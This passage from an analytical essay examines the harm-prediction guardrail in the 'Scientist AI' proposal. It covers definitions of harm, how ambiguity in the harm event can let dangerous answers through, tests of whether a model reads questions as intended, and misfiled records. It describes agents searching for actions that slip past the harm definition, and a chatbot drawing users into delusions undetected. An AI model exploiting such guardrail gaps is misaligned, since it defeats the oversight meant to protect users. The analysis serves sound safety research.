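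LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether doing X, Y and Z will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance of success and a 30% chance that releasing the 55% figure will cause a harm the designers have designated, so the user gets "noprediction". LawZero considers 30% clearly too high, but the rule also depends on the probability of harm if the system releases nothing, which the example doesn't give. If that probability is 1%, releasing the figure adds 3.7 to the log-odds of harm. If it is 29%, perhaps because the user already has a reliable recipe, releasing the figure adds only 0.05, and the rule would probably allow the answer.

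The comparison also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe option, which it may not be if a parent asks whether the berry her child just swallowed is poisonous. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such cases need a separate analysis, and that a guardrail on an AI agent's actions needs a conservative default action for comparison.

Small rises can also add up. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1 and each of a chatbot's 100 replies adds 0.05 to the log-odds that a user comes to serious harm. Every reply is within the limit, but if the rises add up, the probability of harm goes from 0.0001 to about 0.015. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit, on the risk from the whole deployment, and say that designers must separately check or assume that the system stays within it.

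### Who chooses the harm event

Bengio and colleagues regard the choice of $H$ as a normative decision that humans should make, and they don't try to resolve it. They also take $H$ as given in their theorem about how rarely training produces a dangerous Predictor. Their examples include the system taking actions that "meaningfully reduce" people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down, and a chatbot causing severe mental-health harm to some number of initially healthy users. "Meaningfully", "severe" and "healthy" all have borderline cases.

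They write that specifying $H$ well enough to withstand optimization pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. In their view, $H$ doesn't have to meet that standard, because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis. Training never rewards the Predictor for avoiding $H$, so it doesn't push the Predictor to find harms that the definition leaves out.

This reply is reasonable for a system that only answers questions, but weaker when the guardrail checks another AI's actions, because an agent that keeps proposing actions until one passes will tend to find whatever $H$ omits. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) includes a similar worry among its open problems, that an agent might learn to exploit loopholes in the system that estimates risk. It also lists the problem of how to turn a safety rule written in ordinary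 language into a variable with a probability.

### Worse off than what?

Designers might choose "This action harms someone" as $H$. But the philosopher Ben Bradley called the notion of harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it with better-behaved notions (quoted in Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022, *A Causal Analysis of Harm*).

According to *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022), the most widely accepted definition is that an event harms someone if she would have been better off without it. Another approach counts her as harmed if she has lost some basic good she had before, such as health. A third is based on rights. Joel Feinberg argued in the 1980s that the kind of harm the law should prevent is a setback to someone's interests that violates their rights.

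These definitions give different results in three cases. In the first, a case of preemption, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. In the second, a case of omission, Alice keeps golf clubs she had thought of giving to Bob. The third is the philosopher Derek Parfit's non-identity problem, in which a 14-year-old girl has a child who gets a bad start in life but has a life worth living. If she had waited, she would have had a different child, and this one would never have existed.

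| Definition of harm | Alice steals the clubs first | Alice keeps her own clubs | The girl has a child at 14 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worse off than otherwise | No harm | Harm | No harm |
| Worse off than before | Harm | No harm | No harm |
| Rights violated | Harm | No harm | Disputed |

Most people would say that Alice harms Bob by stealing his clubs but not by keeping her own, so the first definition gets both cases wrong unless someone refines it. The second gets them right, but it counts a sick patient neglected by her doctor as unharmed if she is no worse than before. Richens and colleagues also object that it doesn't attribute losses to causes, so it can't distinguish patients who die of a disease from patients killed by a doctor. The third definition requires a list of rights. It also has trouble with a patient who has a rare allergic reaction to a properly prescribed drug, because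 the drug harmed her even though nobody violated her rights.

A Predictor that knew every fact about Alice, Bob and Eve would still need to know which definition the designers meant.

### Two formal definitions

Richens and colleagues turn the first definition into a formula. They compare what happened with what would have happened under a default action, $\bar a$, that the user of the formula chooses. If someone took action $a$ and the outcome was $y$, the harm is

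$$h = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a, y)\,\max\{0,\; U(y^*) - U(y)\}$$

where $U$ measures how good an outcome is for the person, and $Y_{\bar a}$ is the outcome that the default action would have produced. The maximum means that only the possibilities in which she would have been better off count as harm.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%. But treatment 1 never kills anyone, so its expected harm compared with no treatment is 0. The expected harm of treatment 2 is 0.1, because half of the 20% it kills would have survived without it.

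The guardrail rule already compares two options, but that comparison can't replace one inside $H$. Suppose treatment 2 is the only one available and $H$ is "The patient dies". Giving the treatment lowers the probability of $H$ from 0.5 to 0.2, so the rule allows it. Now suppose $H$ is "The treatment kills a patient who would have lived without it". Giving the treatment raises the probability of $H$ from 0 to 0.1, so the rule blocks it, even though out of every 100 patients the treatment would save 40 who would otherwise have died and kill 10 who would have lived. Designers who want to forbid killing might accept that result, but most patients with this disease probably wouldn't.

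Beckers and colleagues use a default level of well-being instead of a default action. On their definition, an action harms someone if two conditions hold:

- The outcome is worse for her than the default level.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

To test for causation, they change the action while keeping some other facts as they actually were. Eve doesn't steal the clubs when Alice does. If we hold that fixed and remove Alice's theft, Bob keeps his clubs, so Alice's theft caused his loss. (Richens and colleagues get the same result with an extended formula that ignores the effect of Alice's theft on Eve.) The default level handles omissions. Failing to tip a waiter harms him in the United States, where he can expect a tip, but not in European countries where he can't.

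The two accounts disagree about an example from Richens and colleagues. A soldier is drowning, and his officer could swim out to save him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and a second will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier.

Let the soldier's well-being be 1 if he lives and 0 if he dies. Under Richens and colleagues' basic formula, the officer did no harm, since the first sharpshooter would have killed the soldier if the officer had tried to save him. For Beckers and colleagues, the default level has to be above 0, because otherwise shooting the soldier wouldn't count as harming him. The first sharpshooter didn't actually shoot, so we may hold that fixed and suppose that the officer swims out. Then neither sharpshooter shoots, and the soldier lives. The officer's decision therefore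 counts as a cause of the death, and so as a harm.

Richens and colleagues reasonably find this result counterintuitive, since nothing the officer could have done would have saved the soldier. Beckers and colleagues point out a different weakness in Richens and colleagues' own account. If the default action is to follow clinical guidelines, then on that account a doctor who follows them can't harm anyone, even a patient who has a terrible allergic reaction. Richens and colleagues reply that someone asking about the drug's own effects should choose no treatment as the default. That gives the right result, but only because the person asking already knew which comparison they wanted.

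The choice of comparison also matters for the two treatments. *Quantifying Harm* (2022), a follow-up by Beckers and colleagues, measures harm against the best alternative that the causal test allows, capped at the default level. With this comparison, as Richens and colleagues note, treatment 1 also does harm, because some patients who die on it would have survived on treatment 2.

A designer who uses either account therefore has to specify a default as well as a scale of well-being. Whether an action counts as harm can also depend on which alternatives are considered. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that hits a fence, injuring its driver, to avoid a worse crash with a stationary car. The manufacturer can argue that doing nothing would have been worse, while the driver insists that the car should have alerted him so he could steer around the obstacle. Their stricter sense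 of harm requires that the alternative wouldn't have been worse, so whether the car harmed him in that sense depends on whether alerting him was an option.

### Whether doubt makes the guardrail more cautious

Bengio and colleagues argue that doubt about the meaning of a safety question should make the guardrail more cautious. If the Predictor has semantic coverage, it still gives some weight to a dangerous reading of $H$, which raises the estimated risk. They give no numerical example, so the numbers in the next two calculations are invented.

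Consider first a simple guardrail that withholds an answer when the probability of $H$ is above 0.05. Suppose $H$ has three readings, with weights of 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05, and that releasing the answer carries a risk of 0.001 on the first reading, 0.02 on the second and 0.30 on the third. The Predictor returns

$$0.7 \times 0.001 + 0.25 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.30 \approx 0.02$$

Averaging over the readings makes this guardrail more cautious than one that assumed the most likely reading, which would have estimated a risk of 0.001, but the answer still passes. If the designers meant the third reading, the guardrail has let through an answer with a 30% risk of the harm they wanted to prevent. If the other two readings kept the same proportions relative to each other, the third would need a weight of about 15% to raise the average to the limit.

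Under Bengio and colleagues' rule, doubt can make the guardrail less cautious than it would be without doubt. Suppose $H$ is "A toxin harms people next year", by which the designers mean a deliberate attack. Releasing a particular answer would raise the probability of such an attack from 0.0001 to 0.01. That adds 4.6 to the log-odds, so a guardrail with $\alpha = 1$ withholds the answer.

Now suppose the Predictor gives a weight of 5% to a broader reading on which accidental poisonings count too. Some are certain to happen next year whatever the system releases, so $H$ is true on this reading either way. The two probabilities become

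$$0.95 \times 0.0001 + 0.05 \approx 0.0501 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.0595$$

The log-odds now rise by only about 0.18, so the guardrail releases the answer, even though the Predictor has semantic coverage by any standard, with a weight of 95% on the intended reading. Even if the broad reading had a weight of only 1%, the rise would be 0.69, still below the threshold.

The broad reading hides the danger because it raises the starting probability. An extra percentage point of risk is a hundredfold increase from 0.0001 but a small one from 0.05. The broad reading would barely affect a rule based on percentage points, since it only reduces the increase from 0.99 points to 0.94. However, the rule's limit would have to be below one point to stop this answer, and far lower for a catastrophe that nobody would accept even a 0.1% chance of causing.

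The masking is consistent with Bengio and colleagues' claim that a dangerous reading pushes the guardrail toward withholding, since the probability still rises by 0.18. But the rise can be far too small to reach the threshold.

### Checking each reading separately

The designers could instead write each reading of $H$ as its own statement and have the code withhold an answer if any of them fails the test. In the first example, the third reading has a risk of 0.30, above the limit of 0.05. In the second, the log-odds rise by 4.6 on the narrow reading and by 0 on the broad one. The code would withhold both answers. This method works only for readings someone has listed, and each statement must be worded precisely enough to avoid bringing the ambiguity back.

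The drawback is that one far-fetched reading can block almost every answer. If one reading counts any disappointment as harm, the system can't tell a student that she probably failed an exam. The designers therefore need a way to decide which readings are plausible enough to block an answer.

The 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues offers a method for a closely related problem, in which the system is unsure which theory of the world is true. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories, one of them correct. If the members vote, the one with the correct theory may be outvoted. So their guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the risk that theory predicts, then uses the risk from the theory with the highest product. They prove that with enough data this risk is at least as high as the true one, provided that the observations are independent draws from one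 distribution and the true theory started with a probability above zero.

If we treat the three readings in the first example as theories, the products are 0.0007, 0.005 and 0.015. The method picks the third reading, and the guardrail withholds the answer. But the proof doesn't apply to readings in general, because it relies on the data eventually favoring the true theory over every other, and records may never distinguish between two readings of "harm".

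A second result in the same paper doesn't require the data to be independent or sufficient to distinguish the theories. The system ranks the theories by probability and keeps each one that has at least a fraction $\beta$ of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. If $\beta$ is less than $\delta$ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the system always keeps the true theory, so the highest risk among the theories kept is never below the true risk. In the first example, the system keeps the third reading if $\beta$ is 0.04 and drops it if $\beta$ is 0.1.

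In the second example, the risk under the broad reading is 1 whatever the system does, so this guardrail would reject every answer. Each reading therefore needs its own comparison between releasing the answer and withholding it.

The paper applies the second result to a disagreement about the meaning of $H$. On one theory, $H$ is true when harm occurs, and on the other, when someone records it. The theories agree as long as the recording works, so the data don't favor either theory. With a small enough $\beta$, the guardrail very probably keeps both theories, and an action that causes harm and hides it from the record would still fail on the first theory. Averaging over the theories might let the action through if the recording theory had most of the weight.

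Bengio and colleagues also tested these guardrails in a simple game. An agent chose among ten actions to earn rewards, but a reward above a certain threshold set off an explosion that killed the agent and ended the game. Over 10,000 games, a guardrail that averaged over theories prevented all deaths when its risk limit was strict, but allowed many when the limit was looser. The guardrail that used $\beta$ rejected almost every action when $\beta$ was very small, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When $\beta$ was close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. At values in between, it performed much like the averaging guardrail, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse.

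In the game, checking the worst plausible theory had no clear advantage over averaging, and whether it was too cautious or too lax depended on $\beta$. But "harm" had an exact definition there, a reward above the limit, and the agent was unsure only about which actions would cause an explosion. The experiment therefore didn't test how either guardrail handles uncertainty about what counts as harm.

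## Testing whether a model reads questions as intended

A list of readings of "harm" helps only if the Predictor understands the words in each reading. Bengio and colleagues name four kinds of test for this. They don't supply test items or pass marks, but examples are easy to construct.

| Test | Example input | Pass | Misreading it would expose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factual and communication-act wording | "The Earth is flat" and "The Flat Earth Society said in 2025 that the Earth is flat" | Near 0 for the claim, near 1 for the record | "x" means "someone says that x" |
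| Paraphrase and translation | "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" and "Il pleut à Montréal le 1er janvier 2030" | The same probability | One wording has a meaning of its own, for example one that includes snow |
| Contradiction and entailment | "Ann is over 190 cm tall", "Ann is not over 190 cm tall" and "Ann is over 180 cm tall" | "Over 190" and "not over 190" add up to 1, and "over 180" is at least as probable as "over 190" | "Not" or "over" doesn't have its usual effect |
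| Domains where factual wording was rare in training | "The factory leaked mercury in 2015", when the data contain only what officials and residents said | Over many such cases, probabilities that fit water samples the testers held back | In this domain, "x" means "officials say that x" |

The flat-Earth pair wouldn't expose a Predictor that treats "x" as meaning "a well-informed person would say that x", because well-informed people also deny that the Earth is flat. Testers need cases in which well-informed people are wrong. Suppose the context states that every forecaster reported a dry night in Montreal, but that a rain gauge there, which nobody has checked, collected 5 mm of rain overnight. The Predictor should give a high probability to "It rained in Montreal last night" and a low one to "A well-informed person would say that it rained in Montreal last night".

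### Measuring inconsistency

A simple score for the contradiction test is

$$|P(x) + P(\text{not } x) - 1|$$

If a model gives "It will rain tomorrow" a probability of 0.7 and "It will not rain tomorrow" a probability of 0.4, its inconsistency is $|0.7 + 0.4 - 1| = 0.1$.

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, measures a model's inconsistency as the profit a trader could make from it. Suppose the model will buy or sell tickets at prices equal to its probabilities, and each ticket pays $1 if its sentence is true. If exactly one of two sentences about the weather must be true, but the model's probabilities for them add up to 1.10, a trader can sell it a ticket on each for a total of $1.10 and pay out only $1. The profit is 10 cents, or 5 cents per ticket. The method also works for paraphrases, because a trader can buy a ticket on the cheaper wording of a claim and sell one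 on the more expensive wording.

A model can get a perfect score without understanding anything, for example by always answering 0.5. When Dragonevskiy trained small models only to leave the trader no profit, half of the runs ended in such uninformative answers. Adding a calibration term fixed this. Code that calculates the probability of "not x" as $1 - P(x)$ would also pass every time, so testers have to query x and "not x" separately and also check accuracy.

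### Paraphrase, negation and translation in current models

There is no trained Predictor to test, so the nearest evidence comes from conventional language models. Their training doesn't directly penalize inconsistent probabilities, so we can't use their error rates to estimate the Predictor's. But the argument for the Predictor relies partly on these models' skill with language, so the limits of that skill matter.

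Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 mostly older models on paraphrased questions about facts and mathematics. They turned off random sampling, so only the wording could change the answer. On one factual test, GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% on the original questions and 38.4% when scored by its most common result across all wordings. But for 30% of the questions, rewording changed whether it answered correctly, answered incorrectly or declined to answer. Across all models and tests, this figure reached 47%.

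Some of these changes probably occur because the model doesn't know the answer and is guessing, rather than because it misread the question. Some paraphrases may also have changed the question, since human annotators judged only 92–98% of them equivalent. Larger models were more consistent.

Some models no longer have trouble with negation. In *Represented but misread* (2026), the base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 (before training as assistants) made no mistakes on statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", though some other models did. Dragonevskiy tested models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, and found guaranteed profits of up to 0.15 per ticket from negations and changes of question format. For a sentence and its negation, a profit of 0.15 per ticket means their probabilities add up to 1.3 or 0.7.

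Dragonevskiy argues that ordinary training causes some of this inconsistency. Suppose 80% of formal text comes from an author who asserts a claim, and 80% of casual text comes from one who denies it. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.8 when the question is formal and 0.2 when it is casual, and more data won't change that. Scientist AI should be less prone to this because its records include their sources, but the Predictor still has to learn that a formal and a casual wording mean the same thing.

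Models also answer the same factual question differently in different languages. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) sampled repeated answers from four models and found that this inconsistency was systematic. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) traces much of it to names. Models were more consistent when they could translate the names of the people and things in a question, and adding the English name to the prompt improved consistency and accuracy. A model that doesn't connect a foreign name with the right person has misread the question, even if it can answer correctly in English.

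*Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) warns that accuracy automatically produces consistency. A model that is right 95% of the time in each of two languages must give matching answers at least 90% of the time, so the paper compares consistency among pairs of answers that are equally accurate. Training for consistency can also have narrow effects. Von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026), in *PolyFact*, compared training methods on 60,000 facts in 12 languages, and the gains from the method that improved consistency most didn't carry over to answers in the model's own words.

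### Two routes to one answer

Scientist AI can answer a question directly or average over hidden statements, and the two answers should agree. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether seven recent models already have this property. One item gives the track records of several news sources and their reports on whether a textile plant will close. In separate conversations, the model estimates the probability that the plant will close, the probability that a certain source is careful, and the probability of closure if that source is careful or careless. The correct values satisfy

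$$0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 \approx 0.307$$

where 0.258 is the probability that the source is careful and 0.307 is the probability that the plant will close.

On average, the direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the answers their own estimates implied by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies, which persisted when Potash reworded the questions. All seven models nearly always passed the simpler check that probabilities add up to 1, so that check alone would not have revealed these inconsistencies. In every model, larger inconsistencies tended to come with larger errors, so testers could use them to find unreliable answers without knowing the truth.

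The test also revealed a misreading of a question about an intervention. The question was how likely a random battery would be to keep its capacity if someone charged it slowly. DeepSeek evidently answered as if the question were about batteries observed to be charged slowly. It gave 0.6735, which is the share that kept their capacity among batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly. Its answers to the component questions implied the correct figure, 0.605.

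### Truth detectors

Researchers also look for signs of understanding inside a model by training a small classifier, called a probe, to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal activations. They then try the probe on a different kind of statement, much as in the test of unfamiliar domains. If it still works, the model probably represents truth similarly for both kinds.

The results depend heavily on the training examples. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reexamined published probes on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Probes trained on statements with both "larger than" and "smaller than" scored 0.97 on statements about Spanish translations, while a classifier that used only the wording scored 0.49. But probes trained only on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than" scored 0.55 in a model with 70 billion parameters and 0.07 in one with 13 billion, where the probe got nearly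 everything backwards.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found a similar reversal with "not". They trained probes on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on ones like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". Probes on a model's early layers tended to label true negated sentences false and false ones true, apparently because those layers represent whether a city and a country belong together before the model processes "not". Probes on the middle layers mostly labeled them correctly. The probes also did worse on statements that require counting or arithmetic.

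Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that probes trained on one kind of statement, among definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics, worked well on the others, but scored only about 0.55 at detecting when a model had changed its answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all these kinds together worked on all of them, so a probe's failure on a new kind doesn't show that the model has no common representation of truth.

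*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) may have the most relevant result for Scientist AI. It found that a probe for what people in a past era believed was almost unrelated to the probe for truth. This suggests that even conventional models partly separate "people believed x" from "x". But the paper cautions that truth probes may respond to how plausible or coherent a statement is rather than to what the model believes.

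### Saying something without believing it

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though both halves could be true at once. The absurdity comes from asserting the sentence, because people who assert something present themselves as believing it, so the speaker seems to take back the claim while making it. A model that can identify this source of the absurdity can distinguish, to some extent, between a claim being true and someone asserting it.

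In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran the first test of this in language models. They asked 12 models whether a woman called Robin makes sense when she says, for example, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that". Most models rated such sentences between ordinary ones and outright contradictions, as people do. In another version, Robin reads "The side gate is closed" aloud from a worksheet and adds that she doesn't believe it. Acceptance rose by 53 percentage points when the models reasoned first and by 40 when they didn't. For ordinary sentences, the same change raised acceptance by only 6 and 15 points respectively, so the models were responding to whether Robin was asserting the sentence or reading it.

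The models did less well when Zheng and colleagues asked them in which situations Robin would say such a sentence and, separately, which situations she might be in if she had said it. The two sets of answers should match. But several models answered that Robin wouldn't say "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is" if she had good evidence that it was safe and still believed it was unsafe, then listed this as a situation she might be in if she had said it. These mismatches became more common when the models reasoned first. Many of the models mentioned Moore by name in their reasoning, so they may have been recalling a rule about the paradox rather than reasoning about Robin. The study included only one proprietary model, Claude Haiku 5.5, so larger models may do better.

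Bayes' rule doesn't allow this mismatch. If Robin would never say a sentence in some situation, hearing her say it rules that situation out. A well-trained Predictor should therefore avoid the error, and Moore's sentence could test whether it does. Suppose the probability of rain is 0.3, and Robin is in a windowless office where she would fail to notice it half the time. "It is raining and Robin does not believe that it is" should get a probability of 0.15, while "Robin sincerely said that it is raining but that she does not believe it" should get one near 0. A Predictor that gave both a probability near 0 would be judging the first statement by whether someone could sensibly say it instead of whether it is true.

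### A consistent misreading

A Predictor could pass every test of consistency and still misread every question. Consider three sentences:

- Ann is taller than Bob.
- Bob is taller than Cem.
- Ann is taller than Cem.

A Predictor can give consistent answers even if it reads "taller" as "shorter". "Ann is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Cem" together entail "Ann is taller than Cem". The entailment still holds if "taller" means "shorter" in all three sentences, and "Bob is taller than Ann" still contradicts the first. The Predictor's answers to paraphrases and translations will also match if it reverses "shorter" and the French "plus grand" in the same way. Suppose Ann is 180 cm tall, Bob 175 cm and Cem 170 cm. A Predictor that reads "taller" correctly gives all three sentences a probability near 1, and one that reverses it gives all three a probability near 0.

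Testers can detect this misreading by measuring Ann and Bob and checking the Predictor's answer against the result. They should compare the two heights themselves, because the Predictor might have reversed "more centimeters" too. The same method works for rainfall, prices, dates and laboratory results. The measurements in the dataset would probably prevent such a crude reversal anyway.

If "taller" is replaced with "more honest", the Predictor might take this to mean "more widely thought to be honest". The first two sentences would still entail the third, and honesty can't be measured directly as height can. Testers could train a Predictor on data up to 2015 and ask about executives who had good reputations then, some of whom were later found to have committed fraud. If the Predictor gave a probability near 1 that all of them were honest, it would probably be reporting their reputations.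 But no test can separate the two readings for lies that nobody ever discovers. Tests also can't yet detect a grue-like reading that changes meaning only after some future date, or a misreading of "catastrophe" that affects only kinds of disaster that have never happened.

Looking inside the network with probes might help. Chalmers describes two versions of the philosophical project of working out what a stranger means and believes. Donald Davidson allowed the interpreter to use only the stranger's behavior, while Lewis allowed every physical fact about the stranger. Asking the Predictor questions provides only behavioral evidence, and probes add some of the other physical facts. But researchers have to train a probe on labelled examples, so a probe for honesty would learn to detect good reputations too, unless someone had already found out which people in those examples were lying.

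## How misreadings could undo the separation of assertion from truth

If a Predictor is asked whether an executive is honest and reports his reputation instead, it has confused what people say with what is true, which is the confusion Scientist AI is meant to prevent. This could happen even if the notation were correct, with every claim attributed to its source and the question written in factual syntax. The notation only labels statements, so it helps if contextualization puts the labels on the right records and the Predictor then interprets the labelled statements correctly.

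### An opinion filed as a fact

Tables in clinical trial reports can contain claims that look like measurements. Suppose one has the row "Patients seriously harmed by the drug: 0". The investigators had to judge whether each illness was serious and whether the drug caused it, so the row is their claim. LawZero writes that contested claims enter the dataset only as facts about who said what, but perhaps nobody had contested this one yet. Contextualization might therefore record "The drug seriously harmed no patient in the trial" as a factual observation.

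Wrongly recording a statement as a fact is hard to undo. Bengio and colleagues calculate the posterior by assuming that every recorded statement is true, and they rely on contextualization to ensure that only true statements are recorded. Any statement recorded as a fact therefore has a posterior probability of exactly 1, and no evidence can lower it.

Suppose the claim that the drug seriously harmed nobody would have a probability of 0.9 if it were recorded as a communication act. Three hospitals then independently report cases that are each 20 times as likely if the drug seriously harmed someone as if it didn't. The odds that it harmed nobody fall from 9:1 to 9:8,000, a probability of about 0.1%. If the claim is instead recorded as a fact, its probability stays at 1. The model then has to attribute all three reports to error or coincidence, and it may give less weight to those hospitals'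 reports about other drugs.

Two misfiled records could also contradict each other, which would give the dataset a probability of zero and leave no posterior. Software can catch this by searching the factual records for contradictions. A single misfiled opinion is harder to find, but testers could add contrary evidence to a question and see whether the answer changes. Answers based on proofs and measurements should barely change even when nothing is misfiled, so the suspicious answers are those that barely change on matters of judgment, such as whether an illness was serious.

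Bengio and colleagues expect errors in contextualization to be rare. They recommend data-quality checks, and more uncertainty or abstention in safety-critical uses. Treating doubtful text as a communication act also helps, though a table of numbers may not look doubtful. But Bengio and colleagues don't explain how the Predictor could be uncertain about a record that it is trained to treat as certain.

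One option is to record only that the pipeline classified a statement as a fact, and let the model estimate how often the pipeline is wrong. With an error rate of 1%, the odds in the example would start at 99 to 1 and end at 99 to 8,000, so the claim's probability would fall to about 1.2%. The drawback is that genuine measurements would become slightly less certain too.

This repair works best for scattered errors. If a pipeline accepts every table from an official body, its errors follow a pattern that the Predictor can learn. Friedl and colleagues prove that if an evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, any system that performs optimally will predict the evaluator's judgment rather than report its own best estimate. Their theorem concerns rewards for answers, so it doesn't apply directly, but training on misfiled records would similarly favor a Predictor that learns what the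 pipeline accepts, because that is the best way to predict which statements appear as facts.

### Truth replaced by accepted opinion

Even if every record is contextualized correctly, the model could come to interpret "x is true" as "competent speakers would call x true". The two readings give the same answer for most claims.

Friedl and colleagues describe a case where assertion and truth differ. Astronomers inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw the planet through a telescope in 1846. Neptune had been pulling on Uranus all along, whatever astronomers believed.

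| Record | Claim | Is it true? | Would competent speakers at the time call it true? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A website says the Earth is flat | The Earth is flat | No | No |
| A textbook says water contains hydrogen | Water contains hydrogen | Yes | Yes |
| An observatory finds Uranus off its predicted path in 1825 | There is a planet beyond Uranus | Yes | No |
| A woman who meant to deceive a man convinces everyone that she didn't | She meant to deceive him | Yes | No |

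Unlike the website and the textbook, the observatory's measurement can distinguish between the readings, because the planet affected it without first affecting anyone's opinion. In the last row the answers differ, but no record shows the difference if the woman left no other trace.

Even the measurement of Uranus isn't decisive, because a Predictor could explain the orbit with a separate variable called "An unseen body pulls on Uranus" and still use "There is a planet beyond Uranus" to represent accepted opinion. It would predict the orbit equally well, but it would need an extra variable and would have to treat two closely related sentences as if they were about different things. The most useful records are therefore factual observations whose wording directly implies that accepted opinion is wrong. These are probably scarce, because competent speakers tend to change their minds once someone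 publishes such an observation.

Assertions can even favor the wrong reading, since people say what they believe. Suppose accepted opinion is wrong about a claim, and 30 authors repeat the mistake. If authors follow accepted opinion 95% of the time, a model with a variable for that opinion needs about 2 bits to encode the 30 assertions. A model that connects each assertion directly to the truth, with the same 95% accuracy, needs about 130 bits. A better model includes both the truth and the opinion, but it has to describe how the opinion went wrong, and measurements have to justify the extra length.

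Bengio and colleagues' compression argument for factual variables works well against treating "Ann said x" and "Bob said x" as basic. It is weaker against "competent speakers accept x", which is also a single variable that covers many settings. Their other argument, that the state of the world causes beliefs, is stronger. It would be hard to explain why astronomers changed their minds in 1846 using a model that left out Neptune. But a model could include Neptune and still interpret an English sentence about it as a claim about what competent speakers accept.

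An earlier version of the safety case, which Bengio (2025) presented in the slides *A Safety Case for the Scientist AI*, shows how little may separate the two readings. He describes a classifier that learns only from examples of true statements, and suggests that it could learn the facts of human science or any larger set that contains only truths. But the same examples would also fit "whatever competent scientists accept", which includes those facts and some errors. Only a record that contradicts one of the errors could count against that reading. The 2026 design targets a full posterior, so its preference for short explanations also matters, but it still needs such records.

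Experiments with language models give some reason for concern. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested methods that get a model to label statements without human answers, or with answers to easy examples only. The methods mostly labeled by whichever feature was most salient to the model, regardless of the prompt. For example, when asked which online comments were sexually explicit, all but one method gave labels that matched toxicity about as well as they matched sexual explicitness, or better. Accepted opinion could also be such a feature, and it is nearly as consistent as truth. Scientist AI has more information than these methods, because it also learns from measurements.

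If "true" had come to mean "generally accepted", the Predictor's answer in the earlier test about overnight rain in Montreal would match the forecasters' claim rather than the rain gauge reading. The Explainer must include a truth variable for every asserted claim, but this wouldn't prevent the error, because the variable itself could have the wrong meaning.

### One word misread in every safety query

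A Predictor could keep truth and opinion apart and still misread a word that its safety checks depend on. Bengio and colleagues describe a Predictor that serves as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, with $H$ defined as severe mental-health harm to some number of initially healthy users. Suppose the Predictor takes "severe" to mean "bad enough to need hospital care". A chatbot that gradually draws people into delusions would then pass every check as long as none of them needed hospital care.

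The Predictor's answers could be perfectly consistent, but clinicians who read the conversations would noticeably disagree with the guardrail, nearly always because it had approved something they considered dangerous. An auditor could also notice the narrow reading if the Explainer's reasons for a low risk repeatedly include the user's low chance of being admitted to a hospital. This requires the system to use the Explainer for its safety checks and somebody to read the results.

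Semantic coverage would keep some weight on the broader meaning of "severe", but as the toxin example showed, that might not change the guardrail's decision.

### What the safety theorem assumes

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it behind its own guardrail would raise the log-odds of $H$ by more than a set limit, compared with never answering anything. Training is partly random, so they ask how likely it is to produce such a Predictor. They sort all possible Predictors into bands by their training loss, which measures how far each one is from the posterior. Theorem 5.26 then states that, at every step of training,

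$$P(\text{the Predictor is dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

Here $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band under the random starting distribution, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ limits how much training can multiply the fraction in a band. If dangerous Predictors are rare at every level of loss and training doesn't greatly increase their share at any level, training is unlikely to produce one. If the fraction were one in a billion and training could multiply it by at most 1,000, the probability of producing one would be at most one in a million.

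The proof only adds up the bands, so the theorem is only as strong as the argument that $C_{\text{bad}}$ and $R_{\text{shell}}$ are small. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither can be computed directly in practice. They expect $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be small because training never rewards a Predictor for the consequences of its answers, and $R_{\text{shell}}$ to be small because a difficult harm requires many errors that fit together, which they compare to a needle in a haystack.

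In Appendix C.4 of their paper, they apply the same reasoning to language. They argue that isolated misreadings are no worse than isolated wrong predictions, and that only misreadings that combine to let $H$ happen are dangerous.

### Ten thousand errors from one mistake

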